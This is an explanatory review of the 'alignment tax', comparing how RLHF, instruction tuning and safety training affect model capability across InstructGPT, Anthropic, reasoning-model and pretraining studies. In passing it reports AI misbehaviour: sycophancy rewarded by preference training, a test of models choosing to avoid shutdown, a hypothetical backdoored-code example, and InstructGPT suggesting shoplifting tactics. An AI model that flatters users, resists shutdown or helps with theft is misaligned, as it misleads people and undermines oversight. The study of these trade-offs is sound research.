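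Labellers liked the models with the mix about as much as those without it, so the results on test prompts alone gave OpenAI little reason to double its training time. Ouyang and colleagues gave another reason, writing that "any technique with a high tax might not see adoption". This is almost the same as Christiano's argument, and here it led researchers to accept the longer training that the mix required.

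InstructGPT is a good example of the research rule but not of the forecast about developers, because no rival had forced OpenAI to choose between an aligned model and a capable one. The team found a loss of performance, judged that it could discourage adoption, and looked for a way to reduce it that took few extra resources.

### The cost in computation

Ouyang and colleagues measured computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that performs a million billion operations per second for a whole day. Pretraining the largest GPT-3 took 3,640 of these. Instruction tuning took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and training the largest InstructGPT with RLHF and the pretraining mix took 60:

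60 / 3,640 ≈ 1.6%

If adding the mix doubled the computation as well as the training time, about half of this computation was used to protect the model's other abilities. The calculation leaves out failed experiments, researchers' salaries and labellers' pay. Leike's guess that alignment cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3 is several times larger, but it covers the whole effort.

The 1.6% figure also applies only to the largest model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's original paper on GPT-3, reports that pretraining the 1.3-billion-parameter version took 27.5 petaflop/s-days. If the compute used for RLHF had shrunk in proportion to the model, it would still have been about 1.6% of that. But the small model was trained with the same reward model as the large one, and that reward model was more than four times the small model's size, so the percentage must have been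 higher.

This is encouraging by Christiano's test, because the share fell as the model grew, while the reward model and the set of prompts and comparisons stayed the same size. But the comparison covers only one family of models, all doing work that contractors could judge by reading it. The share could rise again if more capable models needed larger reward models or more expensive feedback.

The saving in use was far larger than the cost of training. A model with 135 times fewer parameters needs very roughly 135 times less computation to write the same amount of text. For customers who wanted what the labellers preferred, this was a large alignment bonus. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks.

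OpenAI acted on the results before the paper appeared, making InstructGPT models the default on its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, in January 2022 (OpenAI, *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022). Customers had been able to try early versions for more than a year. The models OpenAI sold had learned from the same human feedback through a slightly different training method, so the paper's figures describe models similar but not identical to the ones customers used.

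### What "preferred" meant

The test prompts favoured InstructGPT because they came from people trying out earlier InstructGPT models on OpenAI's website, who had written the kind of instructions those models could follow. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Over 96% of the prompts were in English.

Ouyang and colleagues recognised that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, so they repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The results were much the same, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This is fairly strong evidence that the preference did not depend on the choice of prompts, at least among OpenAI's customers.

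Labellers had to guess from the prompt alone what the customer who wrote it wanted, and they agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. To check that the models had not just learned the preferences of 40 contractors, the researchers hired a second group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the first.

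OpenAI's instructions defined what a good response was. For borderline cases, they told labellers to ask themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them. GPT-3 had not been trained to act as that kind of assistant. A novelist who wanted a strange continuation of a paragraph might have ranked the two models differently.

The labellers' instructions also changed during the project. They put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first for most tasks in the final evaluation. InstructGPT therefore did so well by a stricter standard than the one it had learned from, which counts in the method's favour. But the earlier priority also affected its answers. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 responded with a list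 of similar questions, such as how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT suggested switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

InstructGPT also made less harmful mistakes. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it wrote a paragraph of theories about the benefits. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. The researchers suspected that it hedged so much because they had told labellers to reward humility. It is a separate question whether the gain in preference reflected alignment or just a better product.

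Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the larger GPT-3, even though it scored between 11 and 23 points lower in the table of test scores. It was much closer to a GPT-3 of its own size, which scored 55.0 on HellaSwag and 58.9 on SQuAD. Assistant training had hardly changed what the small model could do on these tests. OpenAI said the process "unlocks" abilities a model already has, because it uses too little computation and data to teach many new ones.

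### When small models also win on exams

Other researchers did find small models that beat GPT-3 on tests of ability. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced a test of nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, including law, medicine and mathematics. Random guessing would score 25%. The largest GPT-3 scored 43.9% when given worked examples. The 11-billion-parameter UnifiedQA scored 48.9%, and its 3-billion-parameter version scored 43.7%, although that GPT-3 was nearly sixty times larger.

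UnifiedQA's developers had trained it further on existing collections of questions and answers, which is narrower than instruction tuning and much closer to the test. UnifiedQA also started from a different base model, T5, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the extra training. It does show that further training can make up for a great deal of size when the training resembles the test.

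Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, came closer to testing instruction tuning. They rewrote dozens of standard language datasets as instructions, using varied wording from 36 contributors, and trained an 11-billion-parameter model called T0 on them. On kinds of task left out of the training, T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets, despite being about 16 times smaller. It also clearly beat its own base model on the same prompts, so in this case much of the improvement came from the training itself.

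However, T0's training data was of little help to OpenAI's customers. Ouyang and colleagues trained a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on an expanded version of that data, and labellers preferred InstructGPT of the same size 79% of the time. Their explanation, which is plausible, was that academic datasets mostly contain tasks a computer can mark, such as classification and answering questions, and these made up only about 18% of what customers asked for. About 57% of the prompts asked for open-ended writing or ideas, where the only available measure of quality was which response somebody preferred.

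## Does assistant training lower a model's other abilities?

Assistant training can lower a model's other abilities, and how much depends on the model's size and how its developers train it. In 2021 and 2022, small models lost a lot of ability, while large ones lost little or none. In 2025, researchers found large losses when they added safety training to finished reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. By late 2026, better methods had cut the average loss in some reasoning models to about one point.

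### Before minus after

Researchers usually measure the loss by giving a model a fixed set of tests before and after training, then subtracting the second score from the first. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, write this as

tax = Φ(θ_before) − Φ(θ_after)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and Φ for its score on the tests. A positive number means lost ability, and a negative one is an alignment bonus.

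The formula doesn't specify which model counts as "before". The base model is a natural choice, but base models do much better when the prompt contains a few worked examples. Suppose a base model scores 50 without examples and 60 with them, and the assistant made from it scores 60 either way. Training has then raised the score by ten points for people who simply ask a question, but not for people who include worked examples.

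Another possible baseline is a model trained to be helpful but not harmless. Comparing it with a model trained for both shows how much harmlessness training alone lowers other abilities. The helpful-only model is closer to what a developer who ignored safety would sell, because that developer would still want a product that follows instructions.

Academic researchers often start from a model that someone else has already trained as an assistant. Sun and colleagues define the tax relative to a pretrained model, but their experiments start from Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, two open-weight models that their developers had already trained as assistants. The experiments therefore measure how much ability the models lose in a further round of safety training, and exclude any gains or losses from the earlier training.

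The result also depends on the tests. *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of AI evaluation by Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), cites a study of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which no longer separated the best models well. A one-point difference on such a test may mean very little.

### Small and large models in 2021 and 2022

Before Anthropic's researchers had trained an assistant with RLHF, they tested whether prompting a model to act like one lowered its other abilities. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave models with up to 52 billion parameters a 4,600-word prompt containing fourteen invented conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, which the models then imitated. On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made small models significantly worse but improved the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters. On Lambada,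 where a model must supply the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered the scores of models of all sizes, though changing the format of the questions affected scores much more. A prompt is a very mild form of alignment, and the researchers warned that stronger methods might lower performance more.

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, found a similar pattern at Google with instruction tuning. They rewrote more than 60 datasets as instructions, sorted them into twelve kinds of task, and left some kinds out of the training to test the model on them. Instruction tuning improved the performance of models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters on these left-out tasks, but worsened that of models with 8 billion or fewer. The researchers suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's whole capacity.

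The largest tuned model, given no worked examples, generally did at least as well as its base model did with examples. But it gained little on tasks that needed no instructions. Seven of the tests measured common sense or the ability to work out what a pronoun refers to, and many of these only required finishing a sentence. The tuned model beat its base model on three of the seven.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported how RLHF affected Anthropic's models, which ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. It appeared a month after OpenAI published the InstructGPT results. Crowdworkers talked to the models and chose between two responses at each step. Some asked for help with ordinary tasks and picked the more helpful response. Others tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more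 harmful response, so that the researchers could train against it. Reward models trained on both sets of choices then guided the reinforcement learning. The researchers did not separately instruction-tune the models on written demonstrations, and they did not mix ordinary text into the training as OpenAI had.

Averaged over seven tests of knowledge, reading and common sense, the small models scored lower after assistant training, a drop that Bai and colleagues called a severe "alignment tax". The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models scored higher than their base models when the prompt had no worked examples, and about the same when it did. Much of the gain therefore probably came from interpreting the questions better. The researchers also gave the same conversational training to models that specialised in Python. The large ones became better at writing code, even though the conversations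 contained hardly any code. However, a simple prompt improved the base model slightly more.

The loss of ability shrank as models grew, which is the trend Christiano's programme needs. Bai and colleagues pointed out that extrapolating from small models would have led to the wrong conclusion. They also noted two reasons their small models might have looked especially bad. The crowdworkers had mostly talked to 52-billion-parameter models, so the feedback suited large models best, and the format of the multiple-choice questions tended to help large models and hurt small ones.

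A small model doesn't have to lose much, as the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT had shown. The training method clearly mattered as well as the size.

Bai and colleagues also examined the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness directly. A reward model trained only on choices about one did worse than chance at predicting choices about the other. The conflict had less effect on larger models. When the researchers made harmlessness count ten times as much in training, a 13-million-parameter reward model became 7.4% less accurate at judging helpfulness, compared with 1.5% for the 52-billion-parameter one.

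### What exam scores leave out

RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score on exams. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exam questions and the RLHF version averaged 74.0%, although scores on individual exams changed by more than this. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam ability came mainly from pretraining.

The same training made GPT-4 less well calibrated. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites OpenAI's results as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF damage calibration even when accuracy improves.

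This can be a serious loss, and a test of accuracy won't detect it. Suppose two models each answer 74 out of 100 medical questions correctly. The first assigns 95% confidence to 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and much lower confidence to the other 40, of which 17 are right. A hospital could use the 60 confident answers, accept about three mistakes and send the rest to a doctor. The second model assigns 90% confidence to every answer, so the hospital has to either have a doctor check all 100 or accept 26 mistakes. The before-and-after formula would show no loss in a change from the first model to the second, because their accuracy is the same.

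Models lose calibration partly because of how developers score them. Most benchmarks give no marks for "I don't know", the same as for a wrong answer, so guessing can only raise a model's score. RLHF can also teach a model to become more confident in whatever the user already believes. Developers could reward good calibration instead, so this loss seems to result more from neglect than from any unavoidable effect of alignment.

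RLHF also reduces the variety of a model's outputs. Bai and colleagues noticed that their trained models usually spread probability over a much narrower range of responses. When asked to continue "The CEO was a", for example, the models were less than a tenth as likely as ordinary language models to use a gendered word. Less variety is a disadvantage if you want twenty different ideas for a story, or plan to ask many times and keep the best answer. Even so, in 2022 the RLHF version of Anthropic's largest code model still did better than its base model at programming when each could make up to 100 attempts at a problem, with the best sampling settings the researchers found for each.

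### Averaging the old and new models

Some of a model's abilities can decline steadily during RLHF. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) instruction-tuned OpenLLaMA-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters. They then repeatedly had it write several responses to each prompt and trained it on the response that a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension kept getting worse, while common sense improved at first and then declined.

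Stopping early reduced the damage but also left the model with a lower reward. The same was true of penalties for changing the parameters too much. The best compromise in most of their comparisons was to average the model from before RLHF with the one from after it, parameter by parameter:

θ_average = (1 − α) × θ_before + α × θ_after

If a parameter was 0.20 before RLHF and 0.30 afterwards, setting α to 0.6 gives 0.26. Lin and colleagues argued that averaging works because the two versions use partly different features of the text for related tasks, so the combined model can use more features than either version alone.

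On two of three groups of tests, averaging also beat OpenAI's approach of mixing in pretraining text, even when the researchers used up to four times as much pretraining text as RLHF data. They suspected this was still far too little, since it was only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. Averaging needs no further training, so it uses almost no extra computation. But it still loses some of the reward, and therefore some of the alignment that the reward is supposed to measure.

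### Safety training added to reasoning models

The problem returned in 2025 with reasoning models. Developers train these models on mathematics, programming and other problems, often with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. This can weaken the effects of earlier safety training. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how much restoring those effects would reduce a model's other abilities. They used s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model that other researchers had made from an ordinary assistant, Qwen-32B-instruct.

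The researchers trained the model five times over on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. In one version, DirectRefusal, each refusal followed the same kind of short, fixed thought. In the other, drawn from the SafeChain dataset, each answer followed a long chain of reasoning. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics tests, AIME24 and MATH500, and on GPQA, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions. The last column gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer.

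| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B with SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B with DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

SafeChain lowered the average by 7.1 points and DirectRefusal by 30.9. With DirectRefusal, the model was almost completely safe by this measure but worse at reasoning than the assistant it came from. Its GPQA score was only about ten points above chance.

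The SafeChain result is a loss or a gain depending on the baseline. The trained model scores 7.1 points below s1.1-32B but 15.5 points above Qwen-32B-instruct. For competitiveness, the relevant comparison is with s1.1-32B, because a less careful rival could release that model as it is.

The average also gives a lot of weight to AIME24, which has only 30 questions, so the ten-point drop with SafeChain is a difference of three questions. When all 728 questions count equally, SafeChain reduced the score from 80.5% to 75.3%, a loss of 5.2 points. The same calculation raises DirectRefusal's loss to 36.8 points. That loss is far too large to be noise, but the size of SafeChain's loss is less certain.

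Huang and colleagues found losses in two other 32-billion-parameter reasoning models. One of them, LIMO, lost eight points on GPQA after training on SafeChain and gave harmful answers slightly more often. The other, which DeepSeek had trained on outputs of its R1 model, lost only one point, but its rate of harmful answers also fell by less than nine points. SafeChain's responses had come from a similar DeepSeek model, and the researchers guessed that training does less damage when the examples resemble what the model would write anyway.

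### How far newer methods close the gap

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this guess directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They asked a reasoning model to rewrite the safety examples in its own words before training on them. If a rewrite rambled or commented on the instructions, they used the original text instead. The table shows the average accuracy of s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B, on four tests of science, mathematics and general knowledge. The model averaged 57.8% before safety training.

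| Safety examples | After ordinary training | After training on rewritten examples | Share of the loss avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 77% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 58% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 20% |

Rewriting the examples helped most where the damage had been worst, and the model refused harmful requests almost as reliably as before, but it still lost between 9 and 16 points. Xie and colleagues also found that as few as ten examples could teach a model to refuse effectively, so many training sets in this field may be much larger than necessary.

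Training for purposes other than safety also makes models forget. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before any safety training, half the 57.4% scored by an ordinary Qwen assistant of the same size. Some of that gap may come from a limit on output length, which disadvantages a model that writes out long reasoning. Developers accept losses like this when they want a model that is good at mathematics, and they rarely call them a tax.

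Sun and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, changed the training steps instead of the examples. Each step moves the model's parameters in the direction that most improves its safety score, and some of that movement may damage other abilities. The researchers used a few hundred ordinary examples to estimate which directions affect general abilities, then removed those parts from each safety step:

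g_new = g − Σ (g · u_j) u_j

Here *g* is the original step and each *u_j* is a direction of length one that the researchers want to protect. In a model with two parameters, suppose the safety step is (3, 4) and the protected direction is (1, 0). The new step is (0, 4), which still improves safety but doesn't change the first parameter. In a real model the protection is only approximate, because the protected directions change during training and a few hundred examples can't represent everything the model can do.

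The new method left both models better at following precise instructions than ordinary safety training did. On IFEval, which tests this ability, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 64.3% to 51.9% after two stages of ordinary safety training, but only to 64.0% with the new method. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 67.3% to 43.3% with ordinary training and to 57.7% with the new method. But on MMLU, the 57-subject test described earlier, the Qwen model lost 1.4 points with ordinary training and 2.9 with the new method. The Llama model did worse with the new method than with ordinary training on two of the four safety tests, and better on the other two. In a simpler, one-stage version of the experiment, the new method increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, so part of the performance tax had become a small development tax.

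In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Zhejiang University and several companies, applied this idea while training reasoning models on harmful requests, mathematics, code and other subjects in the same reinforcement learning run. They corrected a safety step only when it conflicted with the step that would improve reasoning. The average score on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge rose from 45.9% to 47.4% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5% to 64.8% for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4% to 73.8% for one with 14 billion. They also trained DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

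These are very small changes for models that became much safer, but the averages hide some larger ones. The 7-billion-parameter model lost six points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and its gains on three other tests totaled less than half that. Along with safety training, the models received extra practice in mathematics and programming. A rival that gave its model only the extra practice might have gained more, so the true loss from safety training could be larger than the drop from the starting model. SAVeR² defines the tax as zero whenever the score rises, which makes this possibility easy to overlook.

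### Training for safety from the start

The largest losses in these experiments probably overstate how much ability safety training takes from a model that a developer trains from start to finish. Huang and colleagues trained a finished reasoning model for 10 to 15 minutes on eight graphics processors, using only harmful questions, and nothing in that training rewarded it for staying good at mathematics. They described their procedure as simplified, and noted that DeepSeek's own final training stage for R1 had improved helpfulness and harmlessness while refining the model's reasoning. When the SAVeR² researchers removed ordinary problems from their training mixture, the 7-billion-parameter model got worse at mathematics and programming and became no safer.

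Developers also have resources that outside researchers usually lack, including the original training data, far more computing power and a model that can write its own safety examples. They work with larger models too, but size alone can't explain the difference. The models that lost 7 to 31 points in Huang and colleagues' main experiment were more than twice as large as the 13-billion-parameter model that lost nothing at Anthropic in 2022. The training method seems to explain more of the difference. Another reason to be cautious about the academic figures is that a new remedy looks more impressive when the untreated model performs very badly.

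When a developer trains a model for safety and other abilities at the same time, there is no earlier version without safety training to test. To measure the alignment tax, the developer would have to train a second model with the same resources but without the safety part, which is very expensive for a large model.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several small models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and each requiring about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor. For some of the models, about 1% of the training text consisted of invented documents about AI systems behaving well in difficult situations. The researchers then described situations in which an AI could, for example, avoid being shut down, and asked each model to choose between two actions. The ordinary base model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared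 with 9% for the model trained on the extra documents throughout. Most of the difference remained after both models had gone through the same assistant training.

After assistant training, the ordinary model averaged 49% across seven tests. The model that had read the documents throughout averaged 45%, and the two that had read them only near the end averaged 47%. The model that had read them throughout lost 11 points on each of two tests of basic science and physical common sense, and the other two lost six points on MMLU. None of the three became noticeably worse at following instructions.

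Tice and colleagues called this a minimal safety tax. That is reasonable given how much the models' choices changed, though choosing between two written options is very different from acting well. They lacked the resources to repeat the training runs, so they don't know how much two models trained the same way would differ by chance. They also suspected that some of the loss was unrelated to alignment. Other researchers had selected the main body of training text partly because it produced high scores on several of these tests, so adding almost any other text might have lowered those scores. Training another model on the same amount of invented text about an unrelated subject would help to settle this.

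## Was the cheap part alignment, or product quality?

Teaching a model to follow instructions improved both its alignment and its quality as a product. Customers wanted models that did what they asked, which is close to what Christiano and Leike meant by alignment. But assistant training is also supposed to make models honest and stop them from helping with harm, and buyers pay for those qualities much less reliably.

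### The objection and the reply

A base model only completes text, while most customers want their requests carried out. Assistant training makes the model worth more to them, so even a company with no interest in safety would pay for it. On this view, the low cost of assistant training is weak evidence that precautions customers don't want would also cost little.

Measuring only the total cost of the package can also hide a loss on one part of it. Suppose assistant training raises a company's profit by $100 million, because instruction following adds $105 million and refusals lose $5 million. The package has a large alignment bonus, but a rival that copies only the instruction following gains $5 million more than the company does.

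The natural reply is that doing what the user intends is alignment, at least in Christiano's narrow sense. Proponents of the competitiveness requirement hoped for a profitable way to achieve this, so it would be odd to disqualify a method because it makes money.

Christiano accepted that alignment and product quality overlap. In the 2023 podcast episode *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether other governments could use alignment techniques for their own ends. Christiano answered that the techniques work for almost any goal, because getting AI to do what you want is part of the technology. He thought aligned AI could let an authoritarian ruler depend on far fewer people.

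The reply works well for instruction following, but Christiano defines alignment by what a system is trying to do, whereas RLHF rewards responses that people rate highly. It can therefore reward a bad response that looks good. Labellers' preferences can show that a model behaves as people want on the prompts the labellers saw, but not why it behaves that way.

Christiano's definition of alignment doesn't fit refusals well. Under it, a model perfectly aligned with a shoplifter would explain how to switch bar codes, as InstructGPT did. Refusing protects other people from the user, so it counts as alignment only in a wider sense, and the low cost of training a model to follow instructions isn't evidence about the cost of alignment in that sense.

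### The negative alignment tax

In *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, argued that the best outcome would be a negative tax, where the property that makes a system safe also makes it more capable. Even developers who cared nothing for safety would then have to adopt that property.

AE Studio's main example was RLHF, which had made GPT-4 both safer and far more useful than its base model. The leading companies had all adopted it, probably for competitive reasons. AE Studio also pointed to OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which did four times better on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. AE Studio credited this improvement to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning, but one commenter noted that OpenAI had not said whether it trained o1 that way.

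Other commenters thought "useful" and "aligned" were two measures of nearly the same thing in this example. One gave a hypothetical example of a real tax, in which a base model sometimes wrote professional code with a hidden backdoor and an RLHF version reliably wrote beginner's code without one. Another doubted that telling raters to reward helpfulness and ignore harmlessness would make a model any less capable. If that commenter is right, the bonus comes from training for helpfulness, and training for harmlessness still has a positive tax.

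AE Studio replied by distinguishing techniques that developers can direct at either safety or ability from techniques that inherently improve both. The distinction is useful, but it counts against the example of RLHF, because developers decide what their raters reward and can use it to produce a helpful model with or without refusals.

Another criticism was that "tax" could mean at least two things: how much alignment work reduces the usefulness of AI on average, or how much harder it is to build a safe transformative AI than a dangerous one. RLHF may have made the first tax negative while leaving the second large. Christiano's requirement concerns the second, since a developer who skips safety can still use every technique that is profitable.

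*The case for a negative alignment tax* reports a survey of more than a hundred alignment researchers, in which about 65% disagreed that advancing AI's abilities and doing alignment research were mutually exclusive goals. That statement was extreme, though, and researchers could reject it without believing that the tax is negative.

### A thousand examples

Assistant training may be cheap because the model has little left to learn. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when talking to people.

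The researchers, most of them at Meta, tested this by training a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and adapted 50 from an existing dataset. Crowdworkers then compared the model, LIMA, with others on 300 new prompts.

| LIMA compared with | LIMA's response equal or better |
|---|---|
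| DaVinci003 (OpenAI, trained with RLHF) | 65% |
| Bard (Google) | 58% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 46% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 43% |

The percentages include ties, so crowdworkers preferred GPT-4's response outright 57% of the time. The models being compared also had different base models, so it is hard to say how much of each result came from assistant training. A fairer comparison used the same base model trained on 52,000 lower-quality examples, and crowdworkers tended to prefer LIMA there too. In tests with a smaller model, better responses and more varied prompts helped, but adding more examples alone did not.

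LIMA was less reliable at refusing harmful requests, which only 13 of its training examples dealt with. It responded safely to 24 of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and it did worst when the intent was implicit. These results show that a model can become a good assistant without becoming a safe one, but 13 training examples are too few to show that refusals are hard to teach.

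*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* went further in the same year. It used a carefully designed prompt to get base models to act as assistants, without changing their parameters.

### Measuring how much training adds

The hypothesis was vague about what counted as knowledge or format. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, made it measurable by asking how short a program could adapt a given model to a task:

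C(T, δ | θ) = the length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the model θ

The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters. If a short program is enough for the task, the model must already contain most of what the task requires. Nobody can calculate the exact minimum length, so the researchers looked for the shortest programs they could find.

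Without adaptation, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much information as a short paragraph of text, raised the score of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 to 72.2%. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the researchers needed a program of about 625 kilobytes to get the best mathematics score they could from the base model, and about 3 megabytes for instruction following. After its developers had trained that model as an assistant, making the program longer than about 1.25 kilobytes made little difference.

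This is good evidence that assistant training mostly makes existing ability easier to reach, although the developers had included training data for both tests, which probably exaggerates the change. It is weaker evidence about how much computation the training takes. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured the length of the finished program but not the computation needed to find it, which can be large even when the program is short.

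Critics of the hypothesis had pointed out that scores often keep rising as developers add training data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues answered that the last few points on a task may need far more information than the rest. That is a fair defence of a weaker hypothesis, that a little training produces most of the improvement. *Represented but misread* (2026) qualifies the hypothesis further. It found that in some models, post-training reduced the information available at the point where the model answers, so post-training had changed more than the format.

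### Reweighting and new ability

RLHF is especially likely to bring out what a model can already do, because of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, write the ideal result of such training as

q(y) ∝ p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

where p₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving response *y*, r(y) is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Training multiplies the old probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward.

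A small difference in reward can greatly change how often a model gives a response. Suppose the starting model gives an unhelpful response 99 times as often as a helpful one. With β at 0.02, as in InstructGPT, the helpful response becomes more common once its reward is about 0.09 higher. By the usual formula for preferences, people would choose it about 52% of the time. This calculation assumes fully optimized training, and real training stops well short of that, but it explains how a model can seem to gain an ability that it already had and used too rarely for anyone to notice.

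However, training can't reinforce a response that the model never produces. Li and Liu therefore use "creation" only for training that makes previously unreachable behaviour reachable, and they classify much instruction following, formatting and style as "elicitation".

Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code is a harder case. Researchers often compare models by the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. A base model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts looks far worse than a trained one that solves it on 60%, but its chance of solving the problem at least once in 100 attempts is 99.4%. In 2025, Yue and colleagues found that base models often caught up when given many attempts. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could also teach a model to combine two skills it had only learned separately.

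In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) argues that both results can be right because the effect depends on the base model. If the model sometimes finds whole solutions, training makes them more frequent. If it has the separate skills but never combines them, training may fail because there is nothing to reward. Qu saw this in three small language models, where a modest number of worked examples of combining the skills was enough for reinforcement learning to start working. The superficial alignment hypothesis therefore fits the assistants of 2022 better than later reasoning models.

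Labellers preferred the small InstructGPT to the larger GPT-3 because its abilities were easier to use, and a careless rival could have achieved much of the same improvement with a prompt or some instruction tuning. Once both companies sell assistants, the larger model's extra ability is an advantage again. The result shows a real alignment bonus over a raw model, but no company competing for ordinary users needs to sell a raw model.

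### Did RLHF speed up commercial AI?

Some people concerned about AI risk thought RLHF had done too much to make AI profitable. Christiano answered them in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. He had worked on RLHF because more ambitious methods also learn from expensive human judgments, and most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought such training was impractical. He argued that RLHF had not yet had much effect on profits, since training models to imitate good responses worked nearly as well. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

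Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI. Christiano credited ChatGPT's success more to its free, conversational interface and to a public that hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16. Both estimates were guesses about the whole product, so the part due to RLHF would be smaller.

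They also disagreed about what would have happened without safety-minded researchers. Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later, and thought the OpenAI team behind ChatGPT would have found something equally good. Habryka replied that the team's leader, John Schulman, was also partly motivated by safety, and that the only other company to have built its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded.

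Habryka had a point about RLHF, but instruction tuning seems to have depended much less on safety researchers. Google's researchers and the T0 team both developed it in 2021 to improve performance on unfamiliar tasks. Models that followed instructions would very probably have been developed without safety researchers, though perhaps a little later and less polished.

Christiano defends his early work on RLHF by arguing that companies would have developed it for profit anyway. The more certain this is, the less harm he did by developing it early, but its adoption is also weaker evidence about alignment methods that don't make money.

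### Which parts do buyers reward?

Buyers clearly reward instruction following, because they notice its absence every time they use a model.

Customers reward honesty when they can check it. A law firm that asks for a summary of a contract will care if the model invents a clause, and InstructGPT's lower rate of invented facts was worth money to such customers. But a person who can't tell which of two answers is right may choose the more confident or flattering one, so training on people's choices can reward accuracy on easy questions and flattery on hard ones. Ulurmak and Kurban report that sycophancy (agreeing with users despite contrary evidence) varies with the preference data and the training setup.

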